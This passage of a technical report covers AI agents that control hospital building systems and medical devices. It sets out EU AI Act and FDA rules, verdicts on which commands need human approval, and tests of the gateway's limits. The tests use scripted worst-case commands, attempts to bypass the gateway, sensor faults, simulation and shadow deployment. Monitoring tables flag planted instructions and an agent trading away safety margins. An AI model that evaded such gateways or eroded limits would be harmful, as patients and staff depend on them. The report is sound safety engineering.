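For building equipment, the classification depends on the meaning of "safety component". The amended Act excludes systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimization, convenience or automation that are unrelated to safety, but it includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that saves energy may therefore be a safety component or not. If interlocks and envelopes keep people safe whatever the agent does, the hospital has a good argument that the agent's failure would not endanger them, but the argument is much weaker without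 those bounds.

The Commission's draft guidelines on critical infrastructure support this reading. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, they exclude from the category a maintenance tool for gas pipelines where the existing safety systems keep working independently, but include a fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing center. The category applies only to operators that a government has designated as critical entities, and it is unclear whether a hospital's own heating plant would count as a heating supply.

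Manufacturers who build an agent into a chiller may face different rules, because the 2026 amendment removed machinery from the Act's direct high-risk duties. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each command of a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. People must be able to understand the system's limits, override it, and stop it in a safe state. On a noradrenaline pump, a button that only ended delivery would not meet the requirement for a safe stop.

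Under the article, overseers should also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how design and context cause this bias. For example, a warning about automation bias would not give the nurse more time to review the 240 daily requests.

### Verdicts on six commands

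The table applies the procedure to the running examples, assuming the bounds from earlier sections are in place. Its entries are engineering judgments, and an agent that affects insulin delivery would still need a regulator's clearance.

| Command | Needs context? | Worst remaining harm | Time until harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set chilled water between 5 and 7.5 °C | Sometimes | Moderate | Hours | Agent alone |
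| Put an operating room on standby | Yes | Critical | Airflow drops within a minute or so | Staff approve |
| Move the outdoor-air damper | No | Serious | Minutes | No access |
| Raise the glucose target to 150 mg/dL for two hours | Yes | Moderate | Hours | Agent alone |
| Give a correction bolus | Rarely | Critical | Two to three hours | Patient or caregiver approves |
| Change the noradrenaline rate | Sometimes | Critical | Minutes | Advice only |

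The allowed range of chilled-water settings already keeps the operating rooms dry, so a poor choice within it mostly wastes energy. If a technician had to approve each change, they would have up to 24 reviews a day for little extra safety. If the agent uses only temperatures and humidity, a fixed program should do the job instead. The agent is worth having when it can use other information, such as the planned closure of two wards for the weekend.

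The agent should ask someone in the operating department before putting an operating room on standby, because the schedule may show an empty room just as staff bring in an emergency patient. That person can check, and the agent would ask only a few times a day, so each request is likely to get proper attention. The agent may return the room to surgery mode without asking, since a mistake there would only waste energy. Staff also need a button in the room that restores full airflow without involving the agent.

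The local controller adjusts the outdoor-air damper from measurements, a task that doesn't require interpreting language. A wrong position could leave only the freezestat to protect the coil from freezing. The agent should have no write access to the damper, or to the alarm limits and sensor settings that other protections use.

**Temporary glucose target.** The agent might learn about exercise or a canceled meal before the sensor shows any effect. The pump's own algorithm still calculates the insulin, and the temporary, higher target expires after two hours. The gateway should cap renewals, because repeated extensions could leave the patient short of insulin. If the patient has already taken a bolus for the canceled meal, a higher target cannot remove that insulin, so the agent should also tell the patient to check glucose and be ready to eat.

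The limit on a correction bolus depends on the glucose sensor and the record of earlier insulin, and either may be wrong. For example, the record may be missing a pen injection. The agent may propose a bolus, but the patient or a caregiver has to check recent injections and confirm it. While the patient sleeps, a cleared dosing algorithm can continue to adjust insulin without the agent.

An agent that decides hourly is too slow to adjust noradrenaline, and frequent approval requests would distract the nurse from the patient. The agent can still point out something in the record that the nurse may have missed, such as a dialysis session that could lower blood pressure. The nurse then decides on the rate and enters it. If a conventional automatic controller proves reliable in patients, it could take over the routine adjustments, and the agent would still only advise.

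## Testing the bounds before and after switching on

Those verdicts hold only if the bounds work, and good behavior by the agent does not show that they do. A careful agent may go a year without requesting supply air above 16 °C, and nobody would notice if the gateway had stopped enforcing that limit. The early tests therefore replace the agent with a script that has the same credentials and sends commands a careful agent would not.

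The pass criteria below are illustrative.

| Stage | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Worst possible commands | The gateway blocks every forbidden command, carries out every permitted one and reports correctly what it did |
| Sensor faults | In every test, a refusal or the fallback controller acts early enough to prevent harm |
| Network cuts | The agent's last command ends on time, and no old command takes effect after reconnection |
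| Simulation | The worst permitted commands cause no harm that the ordinary controller would have avoided |
| Live readings, no authority | The gateway would have let no harmful command through, in hot, humid and freezing weather, and staff can explain every rejection |
| Limited authority | The agent causes no violation of a limit on measurements, and staff can explain every fallback and override |

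If even one command, sensor or network test fails, the project should stop until the engineer has found the cause. The bounds are fixed logic, so the same conditions will cause the same failure again.

### Worst commands in place of the agent's

For each point in the command inventory, the script sends values just inside and just outside every limit, values in the wrong units, and text where the gateway requires a number. It also attempts actions the agent should be unable to take, such as writing at BACnet priority 2, clearing a technician's command, taking a sensor out of service, or contacting a controller without going through the gateway.

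Some limits depend on earlier commands, so the script also needs to test sequences of commands. It might lower the hot-water setpoint by 0.5 °C a day on a sped-up clock, or repeat a bolus request that received no reply. A language model can help search for harmful sequences, but finding none is only weak evidence that none exist.

The script must include commands that the gateway should accept. Otherwise, a gateway that refused everything would pass, and staff would soon look for a way around it.

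A working bound can also hide a fault in one behind it. If the gateway blocks a command to open the outdoor-air damper to 80%, the test never reaches the freezestat. The engineer should test each bound with the ones in front of it switched off, under conditions where a failure does no damage. For the freezestat, a technician can chill a short section of the tube and check that every fan blowing outdoor air onto the coil stops. This check would have exposed the second fan in the burst-coil case that Ryan describes.

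Interlocks also wear out, and nobody notices a dead one until someone tests it or needs it. If a device fails at a rate λ and a technician tests it at intervals of T, it is out of order for an average fraction of about

λ × T / 2

of the time. A freezestat that fails once in 50 years and gets a yearly test is out of order about 1% of the time. Testing it every six months halves that.

### False readings and lost connections

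Fault injection means deliberately putting errors into a working system to see how it responds. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues did this to two conventional insulin controllers in simulation (*Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, 2021). They set values to zero, froze them, pushed them to the highest or lowest permitted value, or added or subtracted an error. The false values stayed within the accepted range, so a simple range check would have missed them. They injected 882 faults for each of 20 virtual patients. *KnowSafe* (2023), a later study with the same number of runs, puts the total at about 25 years of simulated operation.

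The researchers measured how often a fault led to a hazard, how long that took, and how much warning their monitor gave. An engineer can compare the warning time with the time it takes to respond and for the remedy to work. The monitor prevented 54% of the hazards. It responded to a predicted shortage of insulin by giving a fixed maximum dose, which is dangerous if the prediction is wrong, so the researchers also counted the hazards it created.

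However, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues assumed that the monitor received correct sensor readings. A test for an agent should also corrupt the reading before it reaches the agent or the monitor. At the hospital, the engineer could freeze the reported outdoor temperature at 5 °C while the simulated temperature falls to −10 °C. Slow drift should be tested separately, because an error that grows by 0.1 °C a day never causes a suspicious jump in the readings.

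The network tests should begin just after the agent has sent the worst command its limits allow. Suppose the agent sets the chilled water to 7.5 °C and someone then unplugs the cable between the gateway and the chiller's controller. When the gateway's 90-minute timer runs out, the gateway cannot reach the controller to restore the ordinary setpoint, so the water stays at 7.5 °C. A test that cut only the agent's connection to the gateway would miss this fault. One solution is for the gateway to send the controller a number that changes every minute. If the number stops changing, the controller returns to its ordinary program on its own.

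Reconnection needs a test too, because messages may have queued during the outage. A bolus request from an hour ago must not reach the pump when the network returns.

### Simulated buildings and patients

The tests so far check whether the software and wiring follow the rules, but not whether the rules prevent harm. For insulin software, *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* points out that tests of individual functions and their connections cannot show how the whole algorithm interacts with a patient's metabolism, so a simulator is needed.

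BOPTEST, a free framework for comparing control programs, is a common choice for buildings. Each simulated building comes with its own control program, and a tester can override either its setpoints or its local control loops (*Benchmarking Model Predictive Control Algorithms in Building Optimization Testing Framework (BOPTEST)*, 2023). The simulations include weather, heat from people and equipment, and occupant behavior (*Continual Reinforcement Learning for HVAC Systems Control*, 2025).

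The engineer tests the bounds by putting the gateway between a script and a simulated building. At each step, the script picks the permitted command that brings the building closest to harm, because random commands would rarely combine in the worst way.

The engineer also has to choose what to measure. BOPTEST can report energy cost, as in the trials in *Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2024), but a low energy cost does not show that the coil stayed above freezing. Those trials used a heat-pump building, a single-zone commercial building and an office floor. A hospital would need to model its own operating rooms and the airflow between them.

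For glucose, the usual tool is the UVA/Padova simulator. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* lists its four parts as a patient, a sensor with realistic errors, a controller and a pump. The engineer can insert faults into any of them. *Diabetes Technology* describes a population of 300 virtual patients and reports that a simulated day takes less than two seconds, so a year for all 300 would take at most about 61 hours on one computer.

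*Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* notes that the 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator ignored changes in insulin sensitivity over the day, so the same meal had the same effect at breakfast and at dinner. The 2017 version added these changes. In an older version, a dose limit could pass every test and still be too loose at the hour when the patient is most sensitive to insulin. The engineer can partly make up for this by repeating the tests with a higher sensitivity.

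Some virtual patients will have low glucose whatever the controller does, for example after unplanned exercise, so the fair comparison is with the same patient on the same day under the pump's ordinary algorithm. *Diabetes Technology* recommends simulation for ruling out poor designs and for extreme situations, which make up most of a test of bounds.

### Running without authority

The agent joins the tests at this stage. It receives live readings and sends commands. The gateway checks, records and discards these commands while the existing controller runs the plant. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the medical equivalent, "shadow deployment", in which a device operates in a live workflow without affecting patient care. Shadow deployment is one of several kinds of clinical evidence that FDA raised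 in a discussion paper in August 2026.

The test gateway should have no credentials for writing to the equipment. It should also run the existing controller's commands through the same checks, without blocking them. If the limits would have rejected many of these commands, either the engineer set the limits wrongly or the controller's program has a fault.

This stage cannot show what the agent's commands would have done, because the existing controller still sets the supply-air temperature. As with clipped setpoints, the gateway has to notify the agent that its command was not applied. Even then, the agent may behave differently once its commands take effect, so good results at this stage justify giving it only a little authority.

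### How many decisions are enough

The 3/n rule used in earlier sections assumes that each decision has the same probability p of a dangerous error, independently of the others. The probability of n decisions without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

An agent that decides every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year. To show that it makes fewer than one dangerous error a year, the hospital needs about 315,000 decisions without a dangerous error, which takes three years. An agent that decides hourly needs only about 26,000 decisions, but these also take three years. If one error occurs during the trial, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of decisions, and the trial has to last 4.7 years.

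However, real errors cluster because the 288 decisions in a day share the same weather and often the same faulty sensor. In the extreme case, all of a day's decisions are right or wrong together. Three years without an error would then still support a bound of about one bad day a year, but that day could contain 288 dangerous commands. The bound is looser for rare conditions. After three heat waves without an error, the probability of an error in the next one could still be as high as 63%.

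Running the agent on ten air handlers at once would collect three years of decisions in less than four months, but all of those decisions would come from the same model in the same season. If the supplier replaces the model after six months, the count has to start again.

An engineer can check fixed logic by trying every input, such as the 200 possible boluses on a pump. The limit on chiller lift has 806 input combinations, with chilled water from 5 to 7.5 °C in steps of 0.1 °C and tower water from 15 to 30 °C in steps of 0.5 °C, and a script can try them all in minutes. Limits that depend on past commands have far too many possible sequences to try, so the engineer needs a formal proof, which depends on its own assumptions about the equipment and sensors. Both kinds of evidence still hold when the model changes, which is the main argument for proving the bound rather than the model.

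The agent's record still matters for harm that the bounds permit, such as wards that stay uncomfortable all summer.

### Widening authority in steps

Neubauer and colleagues say that future frameworks for building control should specify, among other things, the test coverage needed for greater autonomy. Until such frameworks exist, each hospital has to decide for itself how to expand an agent's control in steps. It could start by letting the agent control one office air handler, within half the permitted setpoint range and with a technician on site. It could then add night operation, the full range and more air handlers, leaving the chilled water for the operating rooms until last.

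An agent that makes one decision an hour makes 720 in a 30-day step. A fault that affects 1% of decisions will almost certainly appear in that time, but one that affects 1 in 10,000 has only a 7% chance of appearing. Short steps are therefore a good way to find common faults, but the bounds have to cover the rare ones.

Each step should also include the weather that makes its commands dangerous, because a trial in a mild October provides little evidence about freezing nights. If the agent causes a violation, it should go back to the previous step until staff understand why. Wider authority lets the agent use more of the range that the engineer calculated, but it does not extend that range.

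### What to log and watch

Neubauer and colleagues recommend logging prompts, retrieved sources, outputs and overrides. For equipment, each record should also contain the model version, the readings the agent used, the requested and applied values, any limit that changed the command, and the measured result. Staff can then watch a few totals:

| Measure | What a rise may indicate |
|---|---|
| Rejected commands | A changed model, wrong units, or planted instructions |
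| Time near a limit | An agent that is trading away the safety margin, or a limit that is too tight |
| Fallback events | Failing sensors, slow replies, or a plant that no longer matches its model |
| Overrides by staff | Poor decisions, or a need that the agent does not know about |

Alert levels should allow for chance. If the gateway normally rejects two commands a week and the rejections are independent, eight or more in a week would happen by chance about once in 17 years, so eight is a reasonable level at which to investigate.

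A fall to zero in rejected requests also needs checking, because the gateway may have stopped enforcing its limits. A script can test this every day by requesting chilled water at 7.6 °C, just above the maximum. The test value should be harmless if the gateway wrongly accepts it. For insulin pumps, the script should test a spare pump that is not connected to a patient.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* lists three kinds of monitoring that FDA is considering: repeating the original tests against the original thresholds, having independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watching for gradual changes in performance. FDA also asks whether supervisory software agents could do some of this work.

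### Retesting after a change

What the hospital has to retest depends on what changed.

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| Model | Recorded and simulated cases, then a period without authority; any learned monitor trained on the old model's behavior |
| Prompt or reference documents | Recorded cases, then a shorter period without authority |
| Tools, gateway or limits | All command and network tests, including attempts to bypass the gateway |
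| Plant, sensors or patient | The limits themselves, the simulator, the sensor-fault tests and the affected interlocks |

A small change can belong in several rows. For example, a new fan drive may not respond to the freezestat until someone configures the drive's input.

Neubauer and colleagues point out that suppliers sometimes update a model without notice, so changes are easy to miss. The hospital should use a fixed version where the supplier offers one. It can also send the agent the same set of recorded situations every day and compare the spread of answers with earlier days. A single different answer is weak evidence of a change, since the model's output varies anyway.

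A significant change to a medical device can require a new submission to the regulator. If the maker can describe changes in advance, it can include them in a predetermined change control plan, which FDA reviews together with the device. The maker can then carry out those changes without a new submission for each one. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and their likely effects.

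*Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from IMDRF, an international forum of regulators, asks makers to set numerical acceptance criteria beforehand and to have a mechanism that blocks any change that fails them. Changes must also stay within the device's original purpose. A plan might therefore cover a new model version for an agent that sets temporary glucose targets, provided it passes the same simulated cases as the old one, but could not cover letting that agent give boluses.

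Updates by an outside model supplier fit this scheme less well, because the device maker may not know what will change or when. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA expects the maker to evaluate the finished device, whatever model it contains. The agency is asking how contracts and technical controls could help makers detect and respond to such updates. FDA's discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, sets no policy and leaves open whether the approaches it discusses would need new legal powers.
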